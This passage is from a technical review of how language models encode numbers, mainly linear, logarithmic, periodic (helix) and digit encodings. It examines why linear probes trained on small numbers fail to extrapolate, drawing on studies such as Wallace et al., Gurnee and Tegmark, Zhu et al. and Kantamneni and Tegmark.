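A researcher can measure u by comparing the probe's predictions for two numbers 100 apart, without knowing anything else about the probe. The probe extrapolates correctly if u = 1, and its predictions repeat every 100 if u = 0. If u is between 0 and 1, a probe that is accurate inside the range returns about 47 + 300u for 347 and about 1,000u for 1,000.

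Without noise, least squares sets u to 1 and ignores the waves. But over 0 to 99, the wave with period 100 alone explains 61% of the variance in value, so it can do part of the linear term's work. If the linear term is noisy, the probe relies partly on the waves. Suppose its noise has a standard deviation of 10, as before, and the four waves have none. After accounting for the waves, 319.5 of the original variance of 833.25 is left for the linear term to explain, and

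u = 319.5 / (319.5 + 100) ≈ 0.76.

Adding the waves to the noisy linear term raises R² inside the range from 0.89 to 0.91 but makes the predictions worse for all larger numbers. The prediction for 347 drops from 315 to 276, and the prediction for 1,000 drops from 898 to 773. The probe that uses the waves would still score higher on an ordinary held-out test on 0 to 99.

Kantamneni and Tegmark find another way for the two parts to mix. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, most components of the helix are nearly at right angles to each other, but the directions of the period-100 sine and the linear term overlap. A probe that uses only the overlapping direction can't separate the two terms.

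Noise in a purely linear encoding also produces equal steps of less than 100 (89 in the earlier example). But a noisy linear encoding gives the same slope everywhere, so the average error grows steadily. With a helix, the error also rises and falls in a pattern that repeats every 100 numbers. Seeing this pattern requires predictions for a whole block, such as 300 to 399.

An encoding can also combine waves with a logarithm. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a number encoder designed this way, which uses waves with periods of 10⁻³, 10⁻², and so on up to 10¹², a learned function of log₁₀(|x| + 1), and a marker for the sign. The longest wave repeats only once every trillion, so the encoding easily distinguishes 47 from 347. But between 0 and 99 that wave's sine changes by less than a billionth, so a ridge probe would give it almost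 no weight.

### Digit encoding

The simplest digit encoding has one entry each for the units, tens and hundreds. A probe trained on 0 to 99 learns f(n) = 10 × tens + units, which is exact on that range. The hundreds entry is always 0 in training, so ridge regression gives it no weight. The probe therefore returns 47 for 347 and 0 for 1,000, as it does with a periodic encoding.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose a different form, in which each digit t has a position on its own circle:

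(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)).

They recover the digit from the angle of this point, which is a nonlinear step. A linear probe does much worse on the same encoding because no weighted sum of the two coordinates rises evenly from 0 to 9. The best weighted sum has an R² of 0.63 for the digit, and R² for the whole number is also 0.63. The probe returns 42.7 for both 47 and 347.

In both versions, the probe gives the same answer for 347 as for 47 only if the direction for the hundreds digit is at right angles to those for the tens and ones digits. If they overlap, the hundreds digit adds something to the prediction, though not usually 300. Levy and Geva describe the digit circles in the models they studied as orthogonal. The model also has to count digit positions from the right. If it counted from the left, a probe trained on two-digit numbers might predict 34 for 347.

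Refitting the probe on 0 to 999 is the most direct way to tell a digit encoding from a periodic one. With a digit encoding, the hundreds digit now varies, so the probe gives it a weight of 100, and the fit becomes exact if the encoding has one entry per digit. With a periodic encoding whose periods all divide 100, refitting can't help, because 47, 147 and 347 still have identical vectors. The best prediction for all ten numbers ending in 47 is their average, 497, and R² can't exceed 0.01.

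This test is less decisive if the encoding also has a wave with period 1,000, because the refitted probe can use that wave to estimate the hundreds. The vectors just before and after a multiple of 100 are then more informative. In a digit encoding, the part for the hundreds stays the same from 100 to 199 and changes all at once at 200, while a wave with period 1,000 spreads that change over a hundred small steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe decimal digits as a helix with periods 10, 100 and so on. The helix captures how the digits repeat but replaces these jumps with gradual changes.

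### Reading the errors

A single wrong prediction rarely identifies the encoding. A prediction of 276 for 347 could come from the helix above or from a linear encoding with more noise. The change in prediction from n to n + 100 is more useful, especially when measured at several values of n. This change is constant for a linear encoding or a helix, and zero if the vectors repeat every 100. If the encoding is logarithmic and the probe is trained to predict n itself, the change shrinks as n grows. When such a probe is fitted on 0 to 100, its prediction rises by 17 from 100 to 200 but by only 2.6 from 900 to 1,000.

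Comparing three-digit numbers with each other can also cancel out a jump in the encoding at 100. All the predictions here assume that the encoding's rule continues unchanged above 99, but the extra digit or token may break it. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that GPT-J's main axis of variation has a sharp jump at 100. If the extra digit adds the same vector to every three-digit number, the probe's predictions for them all shift by the same amount. The differences between the predictions for 147, 247 and 347 then stay the same, but the difference between those for 47 and 147 includes the jump.

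The table uses the integers from 0 to 99 for training, except in the logarithmic rows, which use the continuous intervals described above.

| Encoding and probe | R² inside the range | Prediction for 347 | Prediction for 1,000 | Change from n to n + 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no noise | 1 | 347 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Linear, noise of 10 | 0.89 | 315 | 898 | 89 |
| Logarithmic, value as target, 0 to 100 | 0.75 | 106 | 133 | shrinks as n grows |
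| Logarithmic, value as target, 50 to 100 | 0.99 | 188 | 265 | shrinks as n grows |
| Logarithmic, logarithm as target | 1 | 347 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Periodic, ten waves, longest period 100 | 0.94 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 0 |
| Periodic, one wave of period 1,000 | above 0.9999 | 203 | about 0 | rises and falls |
| Helix, noise of 10 in the linear term | 0.91 | 276 | 773 | 76 |
| Digits, one entry each | 1 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
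| Digits, one circle each | 0.63 | 42.7 | 38.5 | 0 |

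## Probes trained on one range of numbers and tested on another

Few researchers have trained a number probe on one range and tested it on another. In the most detailed test, from 2019, Wallace and colleagues used embeddings older than today's large language models. They trained probes on a random 80% of the integers from −500 to 500, about 800 numbers, and plotted the predictions for every integer from −2,000 to 2,000. The predictions were close to the true values inside the training range, but the probes failed outside it with all six types of embedding in the plot.

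### How the embeddings failed

The embeddings in the study differ in how they turn a written number into a vector. Word2vec and GloVe store a 300-entry vector for each word, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. ELMo builds its vectors from characters, and BERT, an early language model from Google, builds them from pieces of words. Two more networks, a Char-CNN and a Char-LSTM, also take characters as input, but Wallace and colleagues trained them together with the probe instead of on text beforehand.

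With BERT, the predictions outside the training range mostly stayed near the highest training value. With word2vec, they fell almost steadily as the true number rose. A linear or logarithmic encoding that followed one rule at every size would make the predictions rise, and a periodic one would make them repeat. The word2vec result therefore suggests that the vectors for large numbers follow a different rule from those for small ones. Wallace and colleagues don't explain why the predictions fell. One plausible cause is that word vectors reflect neighbouring words, and many numbers between 1,000 and 2,000 in ordinary text are years.

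These results probably say little about linear probes. The study used two kinds of probe for reading values, linear regression and a three-layer neural network. The main results come from the network, and so, almost certainly, does the extrapolation plot. Linear regression appears only in a separate table of interpolation tests. On the integers from 0 to 999, the two probes had these typical errors (RMSE) on held-out numbers:

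| Embedding | Linear regression | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 275.4 | 292.9 |
| word2vec | 29.0 | 18.8 |
| GloVe | 23.3 | 13.8 |
| ELMo | 21.5 | 13.5 |
| BERT | 64.4 | 29.0 |

Even the linear probe on BERT has an R² of about 0.95 on this range, although it is typically off by 64.

A network can also fail for reasons unrelated to the embedding. In one control, Wallace and colleagues replaced the embedding with the base-10 logarithm of the number, so the input determined the value exactly. The network still had an RMSE of 275.5 on held-out numbers from 0 to 9,999, worse than with ELMo (62.2) or GloVe (174.2). If a network can be that inaccurate inside its training range with a perfect input, its errors at 2,000 are weak evidence about how word2vec or BERT encodes 2,000. Trask and colleagues, who designed neural arithmetic units in 2018, also attributed such failures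 to the networks themselves.

### Picking the largest of five numbers

Another task in the same study requires only the order of the numbers. A recurrent network reads the embeddings of five numbers and picks the position of the largest, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. The numbers in each list are close together because Wallace and colleagues made them by adding small random offsets to one integer, with a standard deviation of 1 when the range was 0 to 99.

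For the extrapolation test, they trained networks on lists of numbers from 0 to 150 and tested them on three ranges just above 150. The first column of results below comes from separate networks that they trained and tested on numbers from 0 to 99.

| Embedding | Within 0–99 | 151–160 | 151–180 | 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 16% | 17% | 22% | 15% |
| Untrained Char-CNN | 97% | 80% | 47% | 41% |
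| word2vec | 90% | 14% | 16% | 11% |
| GloVe | 90% | 19% | 17% | 21% |
| ELMo | 98% | 65% | 57% | 38% |
| BERT | 95% | 35% | 11% | 14% |
| Char-CNN, trained on the task | 97% | 81% | 75% | 73% |
| Char-LSTM, trained on the task | 98% | 88% | 84% | 82% |

Word2vec and GloVe drop from 90% accuracy to the level of guessing as soon as the numbers leave the training range. ELMo's average accuracy declines more gradually, to 57% on 151 to 180 and 38% on 151 to 200. If the test lists were spread evenly over each range, these averages imply a steep fall to about 10% on 181 to 200, half the level of guessing.

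An untrained Char-CNN with random weights beat ELMo by 15 points on 151 to 160, fell behind on 151 to 180, and was slightly ahead on 151 to 200. Its success must come from the written form of the numbers, since it was never trained on text and can't have learned what they mean. Among the test numbers, only 200 has a digit in a new position, because the training numbers from 100 to 150 have a 1 in the hundreds place and those below 100 include every digit in the tens and units places. A network that reads characters can use this overlap, whereas word2vec treats 151 as a separate word that shares no part with 150.

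The alignment of the digits also affects errors on new numbers. Networks usually pad short inputs with blanks on the right, which lines up the tens digit of 11 with the hundreds digit of 110. Wallace and colleagues padded on the left to line up the units digits, and this substantially reduced the errors. An extrapolation test on a model that reads digits one by one can therefore partly test how it handles new combinations of familiar digits.

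### Larger numbers in a question-answering model

Wallace and colleagues started with a complete system, NAQANet, then the best model on DROP, a set of questions about short passages. Answering the questions requires counting, sorting or adding. The researchers probed embeddings because NAQANet was unexpectedly successful with numbers, and they tested extrapolation because of its failures on larger ones. NAQANet scored 67.7 F1 on questions about the largest or smallest item, such as the longest field goal in a football match. F1 measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

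They then picked a random integer and either added it to every number in a passage or multiplied every number by it. Both changes keep the numbers in the same order by size, so the longest field goal stays the longest. To keep the answers valid, they changed only the embeddings inside the model, not the text. They also replaced digits with number words.

| Change | F1, all questions | F1, largest or smallest |
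|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 67.7 |
| Add 1 to 20 | 47.7 | 64.1 |
| Add 21 to 100 | 41.4 | 40.4 |
| Multiply by 2 to 10 | 41.1 | 39.3 |
| Multiply by 11 to 100 | 38.8 | 32.0 |
| Digits to words, 0 to 20 | 45.5 | 63.8 |
| Digits to words, 21 to 100 | 41.9 | 46.1 |

Small changes to the numbers did little harm, but larger ones cut NAQANet's score on questions about extremes by roughly a third to a half. The training range is less clear here than in the probing tests because DROP passages also contain years. NAQANet's training data therefore probably included numbers near 2,000, though not field goals of 2,000 yards.

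Training on a wider range of numbers helped. For each question about comparisons or extremes, Wallace and colleagues added a copy of the passage with its numbers multiplied by 1 to 10 and then increased by 0 to 20. This extra data doubled F1 on questions about extremes when the numbers in the test passages were multiplied by 11 to 20 and then increased by 21 to 40. They describe the method as turning extrapolation into interpolation, which fits much of the test. For example, a 5-yard run becomes at most 140 in the test, while a 50-yard kick can become as much as 520 in the extra training data. Only the largest test numbers exceed everything in training.

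### Held-out decades and countries

The closest test of linear probes uses dates and places instead of written numbers. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's open Llama 2 models news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and works of art. They then trained ridge probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from the hidden state of the last token in each name or headline.

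Gurnee and Tegmark worried that a good score might come from the probe alone. If the model stored only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country, a probe could assign each direction the latitude of that country's centre. The resulting map would look accurate even though the model did not represent latitude. To test for this, they removed a whole country, state, century or other block from the training data and scored the probe on that block.

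Their score, the proximity error, is the share of all names whose predictions are closer to the true location or date than the prediction for the name in question. Zero is best, and random predictions give 0.5. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, had these average errors:

| Data | Block | Block in training | Block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
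| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Art and entertainment | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The date probes lost little accuracy, which counts against the idea that the model stores only a label for each period. But most of these tests are interpolation, since a probe trained without the 1970s is still trained on the 1960s and the 1980s. Only the first and last blocks are outside the training range, and they make up about two of thirty centuries, two of seven decades and two of eleven years. The average could therefore hide a severe failure at the two ends.

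On the maps of places, the probe put a held-out country or state in the right direction from the centre of the training data, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates, and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They add that the model could still be using a hierarchy of labels that doesn't follow national borders. Shrinkage towards the training mean would also get the direction right but not the distance.

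### A count probe that stops at ten

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a linear probe on written numbers up to some limit in a large language model and then tested it on larger numbers. The closest is Ait Hou and colleagues' test on the lengths of word lists, where the prompt contains the items without giving their count.

The experiment used Qwen 2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, with 320 prompts for training (lengths 3 to 10) and 200 for testing (lengths 11 to 15). At every layer, the average prediction was about 9.9 for each of the five new lengths. Like the BERT probe, the count probe failed by predicting values near the top of its training range. The count probe was linear, so its failure can't be caused by a neural network in the probe.

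The hidden states still contained information about longer lists. On held-out prompts, a probe trained on examples of every length predicted an average of 11.00 for lists of 11 and 14.86 for lists of 15. So one linear formula fits lengths 3 to 15 well, but training on lengths 3 to 10 isn't enough to find it. This may be because the differences between 11 and 15 lie largely outside the span of the training vectors for lengths 3 to 10, where a ridge probe has no weight.

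The tokenizer may also have contributed. Qwen writes each digit as a separate token, so its answers for lengths 10 to 15 all begin with the token "1". Among the training lengths, this is true only of 10. If the hidden state just before the answer carries a signal for "1", the probe could learn to read that signal as 10 and return about 10 for every length from 11 to 15. But this can't easily explain the same flattening at layer 4, where the model has barely begun to prepare an answer. Training on lengths 10 to 14 and testing on 15 to 19 would remove this difference, since every answer would begin with "1".

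Another possible cause is that the vectors for neighbouring numbers crowd together. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) finds this crowding in the vectors for counts. Its ridge probe, trained on counts from 1 to 100, was right 76.5% of the time for counts from 1 to 10 but only 62.3% of the time for counts from 91 to 100. According to the paper, a probe needs large weights to separate crowded vectors, and a strong ridge penalty prevents this. Without any penalty, the weights were larger but accuracy was only 63.3%, which the paper attributes to overfitting. If the spacing keeps shrinking above the training range, a probe that learned its scale from well-separated small counts will underestimate the larger ones.

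### Ten-digit numbers and the digit count

A researcher can also try to avoid extrapolation by training on a very wide range. Zhu and colleagues wrote 1,000 addition problems for each length from 2 to 10 digits, each adding two numbers of that length. They fitted probes to the hidden states of Llama 2 and Mistral-7B and reported high R² at every layer for the logarithm of the value.

R² is a weak test on this range. Suppose a probe knew only how many digits a number has, and always returned the average logarithm for that length. If the numbers are uniform within each length, as the sampling procedure suggests, the natural logarithm varies within a length with a variance of 0.345. The average for each length rises by ln 10 with every digit, and over nine equally common lengths this gives a variance of

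(ln 10)² × (9² − 1)/12 = 5.302 × 6.667 = 35.35.

So

R² = 35.35 / (35.35 + 0.345) ≈ 0.990.

Changing the base to 2 scales both variances equally and leaves R² the same. This probe would return about 475 for every three-digit number and about 4.75 billion for every ten-digit number. The same calculation for a probe that also knows the leading digits gives:

| What the probe knows | R² | Predictions within 1% |
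|---|---|---|
| Number of digits | 0.990 | about 1% |
| Number of digits and first digit | 0.9998 | about 11% |
| Number of digits and first two digits | 0.999998 | over 80% |

The share of predictions within 1% of the correct number separates these cases far better than R² does. That share was below 50% on every layer for Zhu and colleagues' probes, so they were less accurate than a probe would be if it recovered only a number's length and first two digits.

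In the earliest Llama 2 layer examined, the probe's predictions depended almost entirely on how many digits a number had. Plotted against the true values, they formed one horizontal line for each length. By layer 10, the predictions followed the true values closely, but they became noisy in late layers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates a number from its length and then refines the estimate.

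To control for length, they also drew a random number for each problem, with as many digits as the real ones, and trained a probe to predict it. Digit count helps both probes equally, but the real one consistently did better. The hidden states therefore contain more than length, which R² alone wouldn't have shown. Neural-network probes had no clear advantage over linear ones, and the researchers conclude that the encoding is linear or nearly so. Kadlčík and colleagues dispute this because their sinusoidal probes consistently beat linear regression on number embeddings.

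Another test probed for partial numbers. In an eight-digit number such as 12345678, a probe on the token "3" should output 123, and a probe on "4" should output 1,234. The share of predictions within 1% of the correct value fell sharply as the sequence grew, while correlation and R² stayed stable.

Zhu and colleagues split their problems at random, so the test numbers have 2 to 10 digits, as in training, and the results don't measure extrapolation. Many of the shorter test numbers also appear in training. There are only 90 two-digit numbers and about 800 training problems of that length, so each number occurs about nine times on average as the first number of a training problem. About 59% of three-digit numbers occur in that position at least once. The existing dataset could be used to test extrapolation by training a probe on numbers with 2 to 7 digits and testing it on numbers with 8 to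 10.

### Moving the model's answer

Zhu and colleagues also changed the hidden states of Mistral-7B to test whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. They did this on four-digit addition problems, most of which the model could solve.

In the first set, they copied hidden states from a problem containing 9999 into the problem 5678 + 1234, one digit at a time, at layer 8. Copying the first digit's state changed the answer from 6912 to 10912, as if the first number were 9678. Copying the last digit's state changed it to 6913, as if the number were 5679. A probe on that last state would have output about 9,999, because the state came from a token that followed three other nines, but the model used only the final 9. So at the last digit, the model does not add the value that the probe recovers.

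The value of an input number also remained readable at every later token. Changing the model's states at those tokens had almost no effect, except at the last token of the prompt, where the model seems to store its result.

They then took the weights of the probe that reads the model's answer, scaled them to length 1, and added twice this vector to the hidden states in six consecutive layers. If the model uses this direction to represent size, the answer should increase. It did in up to 73% of 1,000 problems, far more often than when they only lengthened the existing hidden state. Layers 14 to 19 gave the best results. For 2936 + 3519, the answer rose from 6455 to 12515. The same change in layers 25 to 30 left the answer at 6455, and in layers 0 to 5 it produced gibberish.

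This shows that the probe's direction has some causal influence on the answer in the middle layers, but any larger number counted as a success. When they chose the step size so that the probe would output a specific new value, the model kept giving its original answer. They suspect that adding a vector moves the hidden state away from the states the model normally produces. So the probe's scale, which must be right for the probe to work outside its training range, can't be used to set the model's answer.

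### Estimating the order of magnitude separately

A more recent probe handles wide ranges by splitting the task in two. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama 2 a series of numbers and tried to predict the next number the model would write, before it had written any digits. The probe's target is the model's forecast rather than a number in the text.

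One part of the probe estimates the order of magnitude, m, which is 2 for numbers from 100 to 999. The other estimates the scaled value r, and the prediction is

ŷ = r × 10ᵐ.

For 347, m is 2 and r is 3.47. At test time, the probe averages the predictions for the three most likely values of m, weighted by their probabilities. Both parts of the probe are small neural networks that read the hidden states of the last eight layers together, 32,768 entries in all.

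The probe chose the right order of magnitude more than 90% of the time. On series between −1 and 1, its mean squared error for the model's average forecast was 0.0061, compared with 0.0091 for an ordinary neural-network probe that predicts the logarithm and 0.0092 for one that predicts the value. Piskorz and colleagues conclude that a poor result from one probe doesn't prove that the information is missing.

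This design makes a wide range easier to cover, but it doesn't remove the limit. The probe chooses m from a fixed list that runs from the smallest to the largest order of magnitude in the training data. If the largest training value is 9,999, the largest m is 3, so the probe has no option for millions. To represent 3,000,000 with m = 3, it would need r = 3,000, but r was always below 10 in training.

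A version of the probe that predicts intervals did worse on data with different scales from its training data. Piskorz and colleagues tested intervals meant to contain 90% of the model's forecasts. The intervals contained 88.5% when the researchers trained the probe on a random share of every real-world dataset, 82.1% when they held out whole datasets, and 67.7% when they trained it on artificial series with values up to 10,000. The real data ranged from thousandths to tens of trillions, and the researchers suspect this difference in scale is the main reason for the drop. But real series also differ from artificial ones in shape and noise, so the drop can't be attributed to scale alone.

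### Scoring by distance from the range

The failures in these studies are of different kinds. Some probes stay at the edge of the range, some run backwards, and some are right about order but wrong about distance. A single score for all numbers outside the range mixes these up. It is more informative to divide the new numbers into blocks, such as 100 to 199 and 900 to 999, and to report three quantities for each:

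- Bias, B: the average prediction minus the average true value.
- Slope, s: how much the prediction rises, on average, when the true value rises by 1.
- Rank order: whether larger numbers get larger predictions, measured for instance by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and −1 for a reversed one.

R² combines bias and slope with the remaining scatter. If V is the variance of the true values in the block and τ² is the variance of the predictions around their best-fitting line, then

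R² = 1 − B²/V − (1 − s)² − τ²/V.

Inside the training range, B is close to zero because least squares makes the average error zero on the training data. Outside that range, B can be any size, so R² can fall without limit. Ait Hou and colleagues' count probe returned about 9.9 for counts with an average of 13 and a variance of 2, which gives an R² of about −4.8, or lower if the individual predictions vary.

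A probe that stays at the edge of its training range has an R² of about −3 on the adjacent block, however wide the block is. For a block of width L, the bias is about L/2 and the variance about L²/12, so B²/V is 3. If the block is further away, the bias grows while the variance stays the same. The table shows four invented probes trained on 0 to 99, without scatter:

| Probe | Block | Bias | Slope | Rank order | R² |
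|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 99 | 100–199 | −50.5 | 0 | undefined | −3.1 |
| | 900–999 | −850.5 | 0 | undefined | −868 |
| Runs backwards from 99, half a unit per step | 100–199 | −75.8 | −0.5 | −1 | −8.1 |
| | 900–999 | −1,275.8 | −0.5 | −1 | −1,954 |
| Returns the last two digits | 100–199 | −100 | 1 | 1 | −11.0 |
| | 900–999 | −900 | 1 | 1 | −971 |
| Slope of 0.95 around the training mean | 100–199 | −5 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.97 |
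| | 900–999 | −45 | 0.95 | 1 | −1.4 |

The last probe is never off by more than 5% on these blocks, but its R² on 900 to 999 is negative. This is partly because R² compares the probe with a baseline that always predicts the mean of the test block, here 949.5, which can't be known from the training data. A fairer baseline would always predict 99, the largest training number. The last probe removes 99.7% of that baseline's squared error, and the probe that always returns 99 removes none of it.

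Slope and rank order within one block aren't enough either. The probe that returns the last two digits scores perfectly on both, and within a block only its bias shows that its predictions leave out the hundreds. Comparing blocks also shows this, since its average prediction is 49.5 in every block.

Gurnee and Tegmark give a real example of a probe that gets the order right but the offset wrong. When they held out one type of work from the entertainment data, such as books or films, the 70-billion-parameter model's average proximity error rose from 0.159 to 0.271. Spearman correlation stayed high, so the probe still put the works in roughly the right order. They attribute the error to bias, because the types aren't evenly distributed over time. A researcher could correct a constant offset with a few labelled examples from the new group, but that wouldn't help a probe that returns 99 for everything.

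Refitting a probe on the new range can show whether the information is still there. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues did this with a robot-control model instead of a language model in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026). They trained linear probes to read an object's position from the model's internal vectors in familiar scenes, then tested them on scenes with changes such as new lighting or camera angles. The median R² on the changed scenes was −1.32 for one set of vectors and −3.33 for another. Performance mostly recovered when they trained probes on the changed scenes. They conclude that the information was probably still present but no longer lined up with the original probe.

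## What measurements show about how models encode numbers

Few studies test probes directly on numbers outside their training range, so the shape of the encoding is often the best available guide to how a probe will do on larger numbers. Researchers disagree about whether that shape is linear, logarithmic, periodic or digit by digit. Much of the disagreement arises because they measure different things, such as whether a value can be recovered exactly, how far apart vectors are, or how changing a vector affects the model's answer.

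### Errors that follow digits

Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to solve 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals up to 1,000, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When the right answer was 833, for example, the model was more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. If the model stored values along a line with some noise, its wrong answers should instead cluster around the right one.

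Comparisons gave similar results. The model had to pick the larger of two numbers below 1,000 that differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units digit differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If the model encoded numbers as positions on a noisy line, numbers hundreds apart should have been much easier to compare than numbers a few units apart.

They then fitted a circular probe for each digit. They used the numbers up to 2,000 and held out a random 200, so this tests interpolation. On average across all but the earliest layers, the probes recovered every digit of 91% of the held-out numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that placed the whole value on a single circle with 2,000 positions recovered fewer than 1%.

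That last comparison favors the digit probe. Ten digits on a circle are 36° apart, while 2,000 values are only 0.18° apart, so the digit probe can tolerate angular errors 200 times as large. Comparing base 10 with other bases is fairer because their digits are about as far apart as decimal digits. In most other bases, accuracy was no higher than 20%, although base 5 did better. The low accuracy in most other bases is the strongest evidence that base 10 matters to the encoding.

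It doesn't show that the model stores digits separately, because a smooth wave can pass the same test. Suppose the only information about the tens digit is a wave with period 100. For a number with tens digit t and units digit u, the wave's angle corresponds to t + u/10 on the digit circle. Least squares removes the average offset, which is 0.45, so the probe returns

t + (u − 4.5)/10.

This is never more than 0.45 from t, so it always rounds to the right digit. With noise, most errors would occur at numbers such as 49 and 50, where the margin is small, whereas with a true digit encoding, errors would be about as common at 45 as at 49. Breaking down the probe's errors by units digit could distinguish the two cases.

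Levy and Geva also tested whether the model uses the circles. On prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they moved one digit to the opposite point on its circle at layer 3. Moving the 7 this way should turn it into a 2 and change the answer to 325. The model gave the exact intended answer 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. A linear intervention targeting a specific value succeeded less than 1% of the time. For the digit intervention, they had to multiply the change by 19, and they acknowledge that the model may hold other representations of the same number.

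If the model encodes the lower digits of numbers above 2,000 on the same circles, these probes should read the last three digits of 4,347 correctly. They should fail on the thousands digit, which was 0 or 1 for every number in the data except 2,000.

### The helix and the Clock algorithm

The best evidence for a periodic encoding comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark, who studied additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first applied a Fourier analysis, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods, to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 360 and found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The helix they propose also has a period of 100 and a linear term, but the evidence for these is less direct. They chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. They based the linear term on the numbers up to 99, where the vectors' position along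 their main axis of variation changes almost linearly with the number. The Fourier result is also sensitive to the range of numbers used, since the peak at 2 disappeared when they included 361.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on one addition problem, replaced the first number's vector with the helix's version of a different number, and measured how much the model's score for the new correct answer rose. They compared the helix with the complete vector, its nine main axes of variation (principal components), the waves alone, and a polynomial. The table shows the largest rise each produced at any layer, as a share of the largest rise the complete vector produced.

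| Task | Helix | Waves only | Nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the waves alone do almost as well as the whole helix, so the linear term adds little to what GPT-J uses for addition, although a value probe depends on that term above 99. On the last three tasks, the nine components beat the helix, which suggests that the vectors contain structure the helix doesn't capture. The addition result also held when the helix was fitted on 80% of the numbers and the other 20% were patched in, but all the numbers in both groups were below 100.

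They propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm. Each wave turns a number into an angle, like the hand of a clock, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. On a dial with ten positions, 7 plus 5 lands on 2, the last digit of 12. On a dial with 100 positions it lands on 12. In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last token of the prompt. The feedforward networks in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They suspect that the model uses the identity

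cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

but they could not isolate this step.

Models may use clocks as well as a line because a line alone is too imprecise for addition. A line fitted to 50 principal components of GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99 had an R² of 0.997. But when Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers by adding their positions on the line, fewer than 20% of sums below 100 were right, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. This low accuracy is consistent with the high R². On this range, an R² of 0.997 means a typical error of about 1.6. If the errors are independent, the sum of two numbers has a typical error of 2.2, and only about 18% of sums round to the right integer.

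GPT-J's wrong answers were 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. These errors are unlike those expected from a noisy linear encoding. They match the digit-like errors in Llama 3, but they are equally consistent with an encoding that has a strong wave of period 10.

### Compressed spacing between powers of ten

AlQuabeh and colleagues studied much larger gaps between numbers, using numbers from 1 to 20 and from narrow bands around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. They collected hidden states from six models, projected them onto a single axis and measured how the distance between neighbouring groups changed as the numbers grew. Their index β is the ratio of each distance to the one before. Linear spacing gives a β of 10, logarithmic spacing gives 1, and a β below 1 means the distances keep shrinking even on a logarithmic scale.

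They chose the axis in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variance without using the numbers' values. Partial least squares (PLS) uses the values to choose the direction, as a probe does.

| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
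| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

The spacing of numbers along the PCA axis is far from linear in every model. The numbers are in nearly perfect order, with rank correlations of at least 0.93, except in Llama 3.1 8B, where the correlation is 0.41 and β therefore means little. With PLS, the spacing is less compressed in all six models, although the figure for Mistral is very uncertain. AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that supervised methods hide the compression by distorting the spacing. Another possibility is that the vectors contain a less compressed direction with less variance, which a method that uses the numbers' values can find.

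Part of the compression may come from the length of the written number. The average number of digits rises by almost exactly one from each group to the next, so a model that stored only the digit count along a line would have a β of about 1. A control experiment replaced the numbers with random strings of letters of matching lengths. The main axis explained 16% to 24% of the variance for letters and 31% to 60% for numbers. But in Pythia the letters had a β of 0.53 and a rank correlation of 0.89, almost the same as the numbers. Compression across powers of ten is therefore weak evidence about how models space numbers of the same length.

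A β below 1 would limit how high the predictions of a probe that reads the main axis could go. In Pythia, each power of ten adds a step 0.54 times as long as the one before, so all the powers of ten beyond the training range would together add only 0.54/(1 − 0.54), or about 1.2, times the length of the last step within it. The prediction for a trillion would be hardly higher than the prediction for a number just beyond the range.

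### Twenty-six values from 1 to 1,000

Cacioli's study of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B makes the most systematic case for a logarithmic encoding. He used every integer from 1 to 10 and sixteen larger values: 15, the tens from 20 to 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. For each layer, he computed the distances between all 325 pairs of number vectors, then checked whether they followed the differences between the numbers or between their logarithms. He did the same for durations and physical distances. Logarithmic differences fitted better in each of the 16 later layers, for both models and all three kinds of quantity. At Llama's best layers for numbers, they explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14% to 32% for the differences between the numbers themselves.

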